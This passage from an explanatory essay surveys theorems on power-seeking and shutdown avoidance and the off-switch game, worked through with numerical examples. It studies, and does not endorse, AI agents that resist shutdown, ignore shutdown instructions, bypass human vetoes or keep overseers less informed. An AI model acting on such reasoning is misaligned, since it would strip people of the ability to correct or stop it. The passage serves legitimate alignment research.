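| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The theorem also fails under any other unequal weighting. Guesses about the third mushroom are all equally good only if yes-yes-yes has the same weight as yes-yes-no, and so on for each pair that differs only in the third label. For the theorem to hold whichever mushroom is unseen, any two labellings that differ in a single label must have the same weight. Any labelling can be turned into any other by changing one label at a time, so all eight weights must be equal.

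### What equal weights say about the world

Giving all labellings equal weight is the same as believing that a fair coin toss decided each label. This is a strangely confident belief about the world. With 1,000 kinds of mushroom, it implies a probability of more than 99 per cent that between 450 and 550 of them are edible. A forager who held it and then found 999 edible kinds in a row would still give the last kind a probability of 1/2 of being edible. The walker in the umbrella example learned from a wet day because rain was evidence about the weather to come, but under equal weights the labels already seen are no evidence about the others.

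Micah Goldblum and colleagues base their reply on this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), which argues that real learning problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks are biased towards that kind of structure. They measure structure by the length of the shortest program that outputs the data, which depends on the programming language, as AIXI's prior does. Fewer than one in 500,000 files of a given length have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the file itself. Equal weights therefore make structured data almost impossible, yet most data that people meet in practice are structured. A preference for simple answers is enough for learning on such data.

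Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald give a different reply, which *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) restates. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a *model*, which is a set of candidate hypotheses. For example, *empirical risk minimisation* picks whichever hypothesis in the model makes the fewest mistakes on the data. Learning theory can guarantee that this works well relative to the model. If the forager's model contains only all-yes and all-no, and one of them is true, she will be right about everything after one mushroom. Once somebody has fixed the model, the algorithm becomes a rule that takes only data, and Wolpert's theorem applies. No such rule works well in every world, and the forager's rule fails if the truth is yes-yes-no.

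The replies are compatible, and neither refutes the theorem. Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence about the problems people have met so far. Using that evidence to choose an algorithm for the next problem assumes that the next problem will be similar. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that no such assumption can be justified absolutely. The theorem shows that one cannot prove a learner good without assuming something about the world, but it gives no reason to expect a particular learner to do badly in the actual world.

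### A fork with one end state or three

Ignorance about an agent's goals raises the same problem. The best-known theorem about it uses a *Markov decision process*, a model of an environment that consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whereas AIXI's environments can depend on the whole history. A *reward function* $R$ gives each state a number, and an optimal policy maximises the expected value of

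$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$. The *discount rate* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. An agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 is very patient.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions. For example, suppose an agent can go left to a single end state, Off, or right to a room with three doors, which lead to end states B, C and D. It stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, and it is so patient that only this final state matters. If the four end states' rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Going right is therefore optimal for three quarters of reward functions. If Off represents shutdown, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals.

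The theorem does not depend on rewards being random. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. Off gets the 10 in six of them, so the right branch is better in the other 18. Turner and colleagues call such a set of rearrangements an *orbit*. They say that something holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it holds for at least as many rearrangements as its opposite does.

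They also define an agent's *power* in a state as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

$V^{*}_{R}$ is the value of the best policy for reward function $R$, and the average is over reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent in Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent in the room with three doors has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

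The claim that optimal agents seek power in this sense is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the others it is a detour.

Training could give the goals unequal weights. If 80 per cent of trained agents rank Off highest, the right branch is optimal for only 20 per cent of them. The theorem still holds, because the right branch is still better in 18 of the 24 rearrangements, but the forecast that most agents will avoid shutdown is wrong.

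Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements of a reward function may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though this may be hard. They conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Symmetry, optimality and what goals are about

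The proof pairs reward functions. Swapping the rewards of Off and B in any reward function that ranks Off highest produces one that favours the right branch. Different original functions produce different new ones, so at least as many reward functions favour right as left. Repeating the swap with C and D shows that three times as many favour right. The proof requires the right branch to contain a copy of the left one, meaning that some relabelling of states turns everything the agent could do on the left into something it could do on the right.

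Real environments may lack this symmetry. For example, the room on the right might have one door that leads to B, C or D at random. The agent would then compare the reward of Off with the average reward of B, C and D. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, each branch is better half the time. Having more outcomes favours a branch only if the agent can choose among them.

This result does not require an optimal agent. An agent that seeks the lowest reward would also go right for three quarters of reward functions, because the lowest of the four numbers is equally likely to be in any position. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a general theorem for decision rules with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. A rule is *retargetable* if rearranging the setting can change its choice from one set of outcomes to another.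 If there are $n$ such rearrangements for each setting that leads to the first set, and all the resulting settings are distinct, then at least $n$ times as many settings in each orbit lead to the second set as to the first.

Their simplest example is the video game Pac-Man, with three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death is best in two of them, and a fruit is best in four. A rule that ignores utilities and picks an outcome at random also ends in a fruit more often than in death. But a rule that always picks death, whatever its setting, is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

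Optimality is therefore a largely harmless idealisation for the conclusion that most settings lead away from shutdown, but the agent must be able to find the outcomes. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with two rooms, the first leading to two end states and the second to three. Two of the second room's end states can each be reached by only one action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. A perfect planner has more options in the second room, but an agent that learns by trial and error will in practice find only one end state there and two in the first. If it goes to the best one it knows, it will choose the first room for two thirds of reward functions, even though that room has fewer end states.

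Turner and Tadepalli give a practical example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, using reward functions based on the items the player holds at the end. They point out that DQN, an early deep learning system, explored too poorly to leave the first room under any of these reward functions. A later system, Go-Explore, could solve the game, so changing its rewards could plausibly change where it goes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable in this way, and will therefore produce agents that seek power under most settings.

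A less conspicuous assumption in the theorem of Turner and colleagues is that rewards attach to states, so a goal cannot depend on how the agent reached a state. Suppose there are three buttons on each side of the fork. On the right, they open the doors to B, C and D. On the left, they do nothing, and the agent ends up in Off whichever one it presses. If goals concern only end states, the right branch is still best for three quarters of all goals. But if goals concern the whole history, including which button the agent pressed, each branch has three possible histories. With independent, identically distributed values for histories, each branch is then best for half of all goals.

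Many ordinary goals concern histories, even though hardly anyone cares which dead button they press. Someone who wants to win a race without cheating, for example, cares how they win. Restricting goals to states leaves such goals out, and whether this affects the conclusion depends on how many histories each branch contains. If an agent in Off can't press any buttons, the left branch has one history again.

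### Goals that training leaves open

An obvious objection is that an AI system's goals aren't chosen at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to take training into account. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They illustrate it with the video game CoinRun, in which an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour was compatible both with wanting the coin and with wanting to reach the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

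Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it can either shut down or go on to states it never visited in training. Rearranging the rewards of these new states therefore yields other goals in the compatible set. If the agent can keep returning to $n$ of the new states and is patient enough, then at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals in each set of rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown, which is again three quarters when $n = 3$.

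The argument has the same structure as the mushroom example. Training reveals the rewards of some states, as the forager's labels reveal which of the first two mushrooms are edible, and the proof treats every arrangement of the remaining rewards alike. To turn the proof into a prediction, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the compatible set, which they list as a simplification. CoinRun is evidence against this assumption. If the agent had picked a compatible goal at random, it could have pursued almost anything once the coin had moved, but it went to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, instead of to the coin. A bias towards simple goals might make shutdown more or less likely than counting goals would imply, depending on which simple goals fit the training.

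Another assumption on their list is that rewards are never negative. In their model, an agent collects the reward for shutdown once, but can collect the reward for another state repeatedly. With $\gamma=0.95$, staying in a state forever is worth 20 times its reward, which makes continuing attractive if the reward is positive and very unattractive if it is negative. If there are three states to stay in and every reward is drawn uniformly between −1 and 0, the agent avoids shutdown for only about 7 per cent of goals. The assumption is therefore decisive here, and designers often use negative rewards, for instance to penalise delay.

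The theorem also assumes that a trained agent has a goal in the form of a reward function. Turner later questioned this, arguing in 2022 that training with rewards changes an agent's network but does not ensure that the agent will try to maximise reward in new situations, as a footnote in his paper with Tadepalli explains. Retargetability avoids the assumption that agents maximise reward, but one still needs to show that changing the rewards in training would redirect what the agent ends up doing.

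### Which differences between options count

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. Gallow's target is Bostrom's thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, including survival and resources. Gallow's description of each possible world includes the option the agent chose, so the agent can have desires about the choice as well as its results. Gallow assumes that the agent's desires for different worlds are independent and symmetric around a common average.

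Under these conditions, in any single decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, even if one is to acquire a vast fortune. However, Gallow finds a slight bias towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose one option has a certain outcome and two others are each a fair gamble between two outcomes, with all five outcomes different. If desires follow a normal distribution, the certain option is best about 37 per cent of the time, and each gamble about 32 per cent. The gambles are best less often because averaging two desires makes extreme values rarer, and the best option usually has an extreme value. This bias need not favour survival because, as Gallow points out, a highly disruptive agent might leave more to chance by staying alive than by dying.

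When decisions come in sequence, Gallow also finds biases towards preserving one's desires and towards options that offer more choices later. The second bias agrees with the result at the fork, where going right led to three doors. Gallow objects to equating more choices with more power or resources. For example, someone who wants a quart of milk as soon as possible would not first acquire a dairy. This argument leaves the theorem of Turner and colleagues intact, but it undermines the step from "keeps options open" to "accumulates resources".

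*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends more of the original claim. In Tarsney's framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. An agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose one option over another if the first allows everything the second does and more. If the first option extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Having plenty of money or computing power might extend the range this way, though Tarsney admits that this assumption is a considerable idealisation.

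Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney shows that symmetry alone may not give an answer in these cases. For example, an agent facing four outcomes might have one of two kinds of power. A veto rules out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. A boost raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and gives the others a probability of 1/6 each.

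| The agent's goals | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In each row, the special outcome is equally likely to be any of the four, so both rows treat all outcomes alike. But an agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, while one that is hard to please prefers the boost. Knowing only that no outcome is special in advance is not enough to determine which kind of agent is more likely. This is why, as Tarsney proves, no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

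The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power includes both the veto and the boost, so most goals would make it attractive unless the agent can already expect an excellent result without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. The theorem predicts much less in a world of many competing agents, where grabbing power is risky and rules out options such as a quiet life.

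David Thorstad directly criticises the counting of options. His *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raised five challenges to such theorems, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises three against Turner and colleagues. One replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it might count sheep. If Off at the fork becomes nine end states, one for each breed of sheep, the left branch is best for nine goals in twelve, so by the logic of the theorem most agents will go left and do no harm.

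Either this solves the problem easily, or sophisticated agents would regard all nine states as much the same. The second answer is more plausible, and Thorstad has considerable sympathy for it. But then the number of states on a branch does not determine how attractive the branch is, and this applies to B, C and D as well. A defender of the theorem could reasonably count only differences that agents are likely to care about, but that requires knowing something about the agents' goals, which equal weights were supposed to make unnecessary.

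### From a set of goals to a forecast

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the goals it has, so rearrangements of those goals have no influence on it. In Thorstad's example, someone can help an old lady across the street, which they value at 1, or rob her, which they value at −100. If the values were swapped, they would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder as options means that most rearrangements of the values favour a crime, but it hardly makes this person more likely to commit one.

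One can express the disagreement as a formula. Suppose there are $n$ alternatives to shutdown, and training has made each arrangement of rewards that ranks shutdown highest $k$ times as likely as each one that does not. The probability that the agent prefers shutdown is then

$$\frac{k}{k+n}.$$

Equal weights mean $k=1$, which gives 1/4 at the fork. In the example where 80 per cent of agents preferred Off, $k=12$. If $k$ stayed at 12 while the number of alternatives rose to 1,000, only about 1 per cent of agents would prefer Off. Keeping the share at 80 per cent would require $k=4{,}000$. In these terms, Thorstad's point about the old lady is that $k$ grows with $n$, because a decent upbringing turns a person against crimes in general and doesn't have to address each one separately.

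Whether training does the same for AI systems is an empirical question, but neither Thorstad nor Krakovna and Kramar have measured $k$. Thorstad argues that training can, since language models already understand morality well. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows that the model knows what people consider wrong, but an agent can know this without being guided by it. Krakovna and Kramar's result assumes that training does not affect how the agent ranks unfamiliar states, which their own example contradicts.

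Thorstad's remaining challenge is that even a reliable forecast that agents will avoid shutdown would not show that they will disempower humanity. Money would help most people achieve their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and an agent might want it in order to save whales. They acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking this kind of power takes power away from others. Tarsney adds that this depends on whether agents want different things and refuse to defer to one another.

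The theorem shows that, in environments with the right symmetry, more of the possible arrangements of rewards favour keeping options open than favour giving them up. This is useful to a designer because it means that an agent may avoid shutdown even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. Forecasting how often this will happen requires a further premise about which goals training produces. Tarsney, who does not claim that real agents' goals are random, says that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Symmetry alone cannot show that the chance is that high, or that it is low enough to ignore.

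## The off-switch game: when a machine should defer to a person

The agents at the fork knew how much they valued each end state, so they could learn nothing about their goals from an attempt to switch them off. But if a machine wants whatever a particular person wants and is unsure what that is, the person reaching for the switch is evidence that the machine is about to do something wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a two-player model and proved that the machine has no incentive to disable its off switch if the person is rational. Other researchers have since replaced most of the proof's assumptions, and the result often changes.

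### The game and its main theorem

A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, and it moves first. It can act at once, for a payoff of $U$, or switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. It can also *defer* by proposing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it, for a payoff of $U$, or switch the robot off, for a payoff of 0. Acting at once covers every way of bypassing the human, including disabling the off switch.

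Suppose the action is worth 2 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. A rational human approves the action if it is worth 2 and vetoes it if it is worth −1, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2. The difference of 0.4 is the expected loss that the veto prevents.

The general proof takes only a few lines. Let $G$ be the action's expected gain, counting only the cases where $U$ is positive, and let $L$ be its expected loss, counting only those where $U$ is negative. In the example, $G$ is 1.2 and $L$ is 0.4. Acting yields $G-L$, switching off yields 0, and deferring to a rational human yields $G$. The advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is therefore

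$$\Delta = G-\max(G-L,\,0)=\min(L,\,G).$$

The robot's expected gain from deferring is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The robot may be 99 per cent sure the action is good and still prefer to ask.

### Why the answer is worth having

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their reasoning matches a 1967 theorem about the value of information by the statistician I. J. Good. Good proved that free evidence never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. For example, the walker on the first morning put the probability of rain at 0.2 and left the umbrella at home, for an expected utility of 8. With a free and perfectly reliable forecast, the walker would take the umbrella only on wet days, for an expected utility of 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.4.

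To prove the theorem, let $f^*$ be the best action without the evidence. Whatever evidence $E$ arrives, the agent can still choose $f^*$, so the best action in light of $E$ must be at least as good. Averaging over everything the agent might learn gives

$$\sum_E p(E)\max_f \mathbb{E}[f\mid E]\;\ge\;\sum_E p(E)\,\mathbb{E}[f^*\mid E]\;=\;\max_f\mathbb{E}[f].$$

In the off-switch game, the evidence is the human's answer. A robot that trusts the human prefers to act after an approval and to be off after a veto. Deferring produces these results, so the off-switch theorem is a special case of Good's theorem.

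The off-switch result therefore needs Good's premises as well as its own. The evidence has to be free, and the agent has to maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists further conditions, including that the agent's choice of action must not affect the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. Information can also do harm if other people react to the agent having it.

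### A human who makes mistakes

Let the human give the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring now yields

$$0.6\times 2(1-e)-0.4\,e=1.2-1.6e.$$

With an error rate of 10 per cent, deferring is worth 1.04, more than the 0.8 from acting at once, so the robot still defers. At 25 per cent the two are equal, and above that the robot bypasses the human.

The reason is that a veto is weaker evidence against the action when the human errs more often. If $e=0.1$, the probability that the action is good and the human vetoes it by mistake is 0.06, and the probability that it is bad and she vetoes it correctly is 0.36. Going ahead despite the veto would gain 2 in the first case and lose 1 in the second. Weighted by these probabilities, the gain is 0.12 and the loss is 0.36, so the robot does better to accept the veto. If $e=0.3$, the two probabilities are 0.18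 and 0.28, so the weighted gain is 0.36 and the loss is 0.28. The robot would then do better to go ahead even after a veto, so it has no reason to give the human a veto.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler's answer would give it very little information.

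Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed any pattern of errors and any beliefs about $U$. They showed that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the human's reliability in each case. Let $v$ be the chance that she vetoes a good action and $m$ the chance that she misses a bad one. Deferring yields $G(1-v)-mL$, so it beats acting when

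$$(1-m)L>vG.$$

The left side is the harm her vetoes prevent, and the right side is the benefit they block. In the example, deferring to a permissive human, who lets through 40 per cent of bad actions but never blocks a good one, is worth 1.04. Deferring to a nervous human, who blocks 40 per cent of good actions but never lets a bad one through, is worth only 0.72, less than acting at once. The robot will therefore defer to the permissive human but act without consulting the nervous one.

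Wängberg and colleagues describe a fallible human as a rational player who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that people do not try to minimise their own utility. The objection applies to the description but does not affect this calculation, because with only two options the wrong choice is also the worst one.

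### A robot that is certain

As the robot becomes more confident, it gains less from asking, and the human must make fewer mistakes for asking to be worthwhile. Suppose the action is still worth either 2 or −1, and the human is equally likely to err in both cases.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a rational human | Error rate at which the robot stops deferring |
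|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 1.97 | 1.98 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | any error at all |

The last row illustrates a corollary that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew from their theorem. If the robot is certain of $U$, deferring is optimal only if the human is rational, and even then it is no better than acting at once. If there is any chance that the human will veto the action by mistake, the robot prefers to act.

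This creates a difficulty for machines that learn. Each observation of the human's preferences may move the robot down the table, so its incentive to defer can shrink as it gathers evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related problem. In their game, the human's answer is the robot's only source of information about $U$. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

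A robot can also be certain but wrong. Benavoli and colleagues modelled a robot that learns a person's tastes from her choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. In 1,000 simulated runs, it saw 30 comparisons containing random errors and then had to decide whether to adopt a new option, keep the old one or ask. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes asked. A robot that computed only a single best estimate of her tastes, as a standard neural network does, never asked, because its method did not measure uncertainty, even though it had no more evidence than the others.

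Designers should not make robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is too uncertain may defer when acting would be better. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.9 and the human errs 10 per cent of the time. Acting yields 1.7 and deferring 1.61, so a robot with accurate beliefs acts. If its designer made it believe the probability was 0.6, it would defer and lose 0.09. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain increased its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

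### A human who is just part of the weather

The theorem also requires the human's choice to depend on $U$. In the first example, a rational human approves the 60 per cent of proposals that are good, and deferring is worth 1.2. Suppose the robot instead believes that she approves 60 per cent at random. Deferring is then worth only 60 per cent of the expected value of acting, or 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Whatever the rate of random approval, the value of deferring cannot exceed the better of acting and switching off, so the robot has no incentive to defer.

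For a robot whose beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues separate the two effects:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, $\pi'$ is how steeply this rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because she is more likely to approve better actions. It is zero if she decides at random or if the robot has no uncertainty ($\sigma^2=0$). The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

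### When asking has a price, and when the game goes on

In the original game, asking the human does not reduce utility. If asking reduces utility by $c$, the robot in the first example defers to a rational human only if $c$ is below 0.4. Human errors also make deferring less valuable, so the limit falls to 0.24 if the human is wrong 10 per cent of the time. In the signalling game, any reduction in utility from asking, however small, makes a robot without uncertainty bypass even a rational human.

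People also have to decide how carefully to check what a machine proposes. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) has separate penalties for asking and for overseeing. If the human trusts the machine without checking, asking adds a penalty without changing the outcome. If she checks, the benefit of her correction has to make up for both penalties. In the off-switch example, penalties of 0.1 for asking and another 0.4 for checking would reduce the value of deferring to 0.7, and the robot would act.

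In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) relax three assumptions, one at a time. They first let the game last 100 rounds, with two possible actions worth −1 and 1. The robot proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut off. It would obey in a one-round game, but here it could still earn up to 99 points by staying on and asking about the other action, so it pauses and ignores the instruction. They fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If the human still says "off", the robot can infer that nothing else it might propose is worth doing.

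Next they considered a human who makes mistakes. Long plans are harder to judge than single actions, so her error rate is likely to rise in a game with many rounds. The robot can reduce her errors by asking about one small step at a time, but this requires many more questions. Their third change subtracts from the payoff for each answer, so asking about every small step lowers the total substantially. A household robot that asked permission before picking up every mug would be nearly useless, and the best robot would sometimes act without asking.

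In Freedman and Gleave's examples, the robots that ignore a shutdown instruction mostly pause or ask about something else, and seldom carry out the action the human has just rejected. They suggest that deference may therefore fail gracefully. This is encouraging if the human mainly wants to stop a particular action, but less so if they want the machine off.

### When the robot knows something the human does not

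So far, the human has known everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) removed this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They found that the robot may still act without consulting the human, even when she is rational, has the same goals as the robot and can be consulted without penalty.

In their File Deletion Game, a person wants a machine to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The machine has some code that is equally likely to be legacy code, made for 1.0, or modern code, made for 2.0, and only the machine knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

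| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, a person with version 1.0 faces an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while one with version 2.0 faces an average of 2 and approves. Only the second row contributes to the expected payoff, which is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the machine instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the person's answers stay the same, but the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best possible pair of policies.

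In the first column, with legacy code, she would veto the action when it was worth 3 and approve it when it was worth −1. She reasons perfectly from what she knows, but $v$ and $m$ are both 1, so the machine does better without her. With modern code, both are 0. The original theorem assumed that a rational human makes no mistakes, which is true only if she also knows enough.

The machine also helps the person indirectly by asking only about modern code, because she then knows that any code she is asked about is modern. In the best policies, the choice of whether to defer therefore works as a signal.

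Garber and colleagues proved that the original result still holds if the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. There is then a best pair of policies in which the machine always defers, even if the human is uncertain about the state of the world. If instead the machine knows everything relevant that the human knows, there is a best pair in which it never defers.

Telling the human more does not always move the machine towards deferring. In one variant of the game, the operating system has three equally likely versions and the code has two equally likely types, A and B.

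| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the machine's best policy is to ask about both types. She approves only on 2.0, and the expected payoff is 6/6. Running A without asking would reduce it to 5/6. If she can see the full number, she can safely approve B on both 1.1 and 2.0, but only if she knows that the code is B. The machine therefore asks about B and runs A without asking, which raises the payoff to 8/6. If it still asked about both, the payoff would be only 7/6.

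Giving either player more information never lowers the expected payoff under the best policies, in line with Good's theorem, but it can make the machine defer less. Giving the machine less information or letting it send messages can also make it defer less. For any limited number of possible messages, Garber and colleagues constructed a game in which adding one more changes the machine from always deferring to almost never deferring. But if the machine can report everything it has observed, it can always defer without lowering the expected payoff.

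These results do not depend entirely on the human working out what a question implies. Garber and colleagues also considered a person who ignores the machine's reasons for asking. Giving her more information can still make the machine defer less and can now also reduce the payoff, so the machine may have an incentive to keep her less informed.

The machine in these examples bypasses the human because, by the payoffs in the table, this is best for her. But on version 1.1 it runs code A at a loss of 2, and she would have stopped it if she had known what it was about to run. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs in such a game may not capture everything a person wants, and someone might reasonably give up some average payoff to keep control. They leave open how often cases like theirs arise in practice.

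### A robot with a wrong model of the human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the off-switch game as an example of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), in which a human and a machine share a reward function that only the human knows. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens if a programmer makes a mistake in the machine's description of that function.

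In Carey's example, an action is worth $2-52\theta$ to the human, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The machine does not know $\theta$. With probability 0.1, independently of $\theta$, its program contains a sign error that makes it believe the action is worth $2+52\theta$. It then expects the action to be worth either 2 or 54, and both are better than the safe alternative or shutting down. When the human tells it to shut down, the faulty machine can only explain this as one of the rare slips it expects from her, because neither value of $\theta$ that it considers possible would make her right.

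The error and the bad value of $\theta$ occur together 5 per cent of the time and cause a loss of 50. This contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value whatever the human does.

Carey compares this with a machine that must obey a shutdown instruction because its designers built in a separate override. The human can now order the safe alternative and shut the machine down if it disobeys. This yields 1 when the machine works properly and 0 when it does not, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty machine can find a way to avoid the state in which the button works, it will do so, and the expected value is negative again. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a machine with no incentive to remove it.

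The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's utility are correct, so it does not apply to the faulty machine. As with the misspecified learners discussed earlier, more evidence of the usual kind will not correct the machine's beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed misspecification as future work. Carey argues that the assumption of correct beliefs is a poor one to rely on here, because people want a shutdown button for exactly the cases in which the rest of the design has gone wrong.

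### Which decision theory the robot follows

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines the premises that the game inherits from Good. An agent that gives special weight to bad outcomes may refuse free evidence because the evidence could be misleading. The cautious walker, who compared only worst outcomes, is an extreme case. In the first example, a robot with the same rule would switch itself off rather than consult a human who had even a tiny chance of wrongly approving the action, because the worst result of asking is −1 and the worst result of switching off is 0. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also prefer to go without free evidence.

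Good's theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine will at best approximate it, and a sensible machine would know this. If the robot thinks that it will misinterpret the human's answer 30 per cent of the time and do the opposite of what she wants, deferring is worth 0.72, the same as if the human made the mistakes. The chance of faulty updating has to be fairly large to matter in this example, but Neth argues that any chance above zero can matter in some decision.

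In the second argument, Neth grants all of Good's premises. An assistant called Rob is considering booking a hotel for Alice, and believes that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Deferring to Alice would be worth 40.5 if her answer always reflected her preferences. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, because of a bad connection or because she is deceiving herself, Rob does better by booking without asking.

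Rob still values information, but the analogy with Good's theorem is imperfect, because an agent that learns something keeps all its original options, while a robot that defers has to do what the human says. Suppose Alice's answer is misleading 2 per cent of the time. Deferring then has an expected value of 39.68. If Rob could hear her answer and then decide for himself, he would expect 40, because he would book the hotel even after a "no". A binding veto can therefore lower his expected payoff, which free information never does. The two are equivalent in the original game only because the human there is never wrong.

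The result also makes Rob's prior important. The off-switch game was motivated by the concern that designers cannot write down the right utility function, so a machine should remain uncertain and ask. Neth objects that the right prior over utility functions may be just as hard to write down. Suppose the robot in the first example wrongly puts the chance of a good action at 0.99, and the human errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot will act, because with that prior it defers only if the human's error rate is below 0.5 per cent. The true expected value is 0.8 for acting and 1.12 for deferring.

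### How far the result generalises

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present their game as a stand-in for much more complicated situations that involve many people and machines, communication and deception. They believe its core insights generalise, especially the idea that agents should be uncertain about the quality of their actions.

A conditional version of this claim does generalise. Adding the cost of asking to the earlier condition, a robot that would otherwise act should defer when

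$$(1-m)L>vG+c.$$

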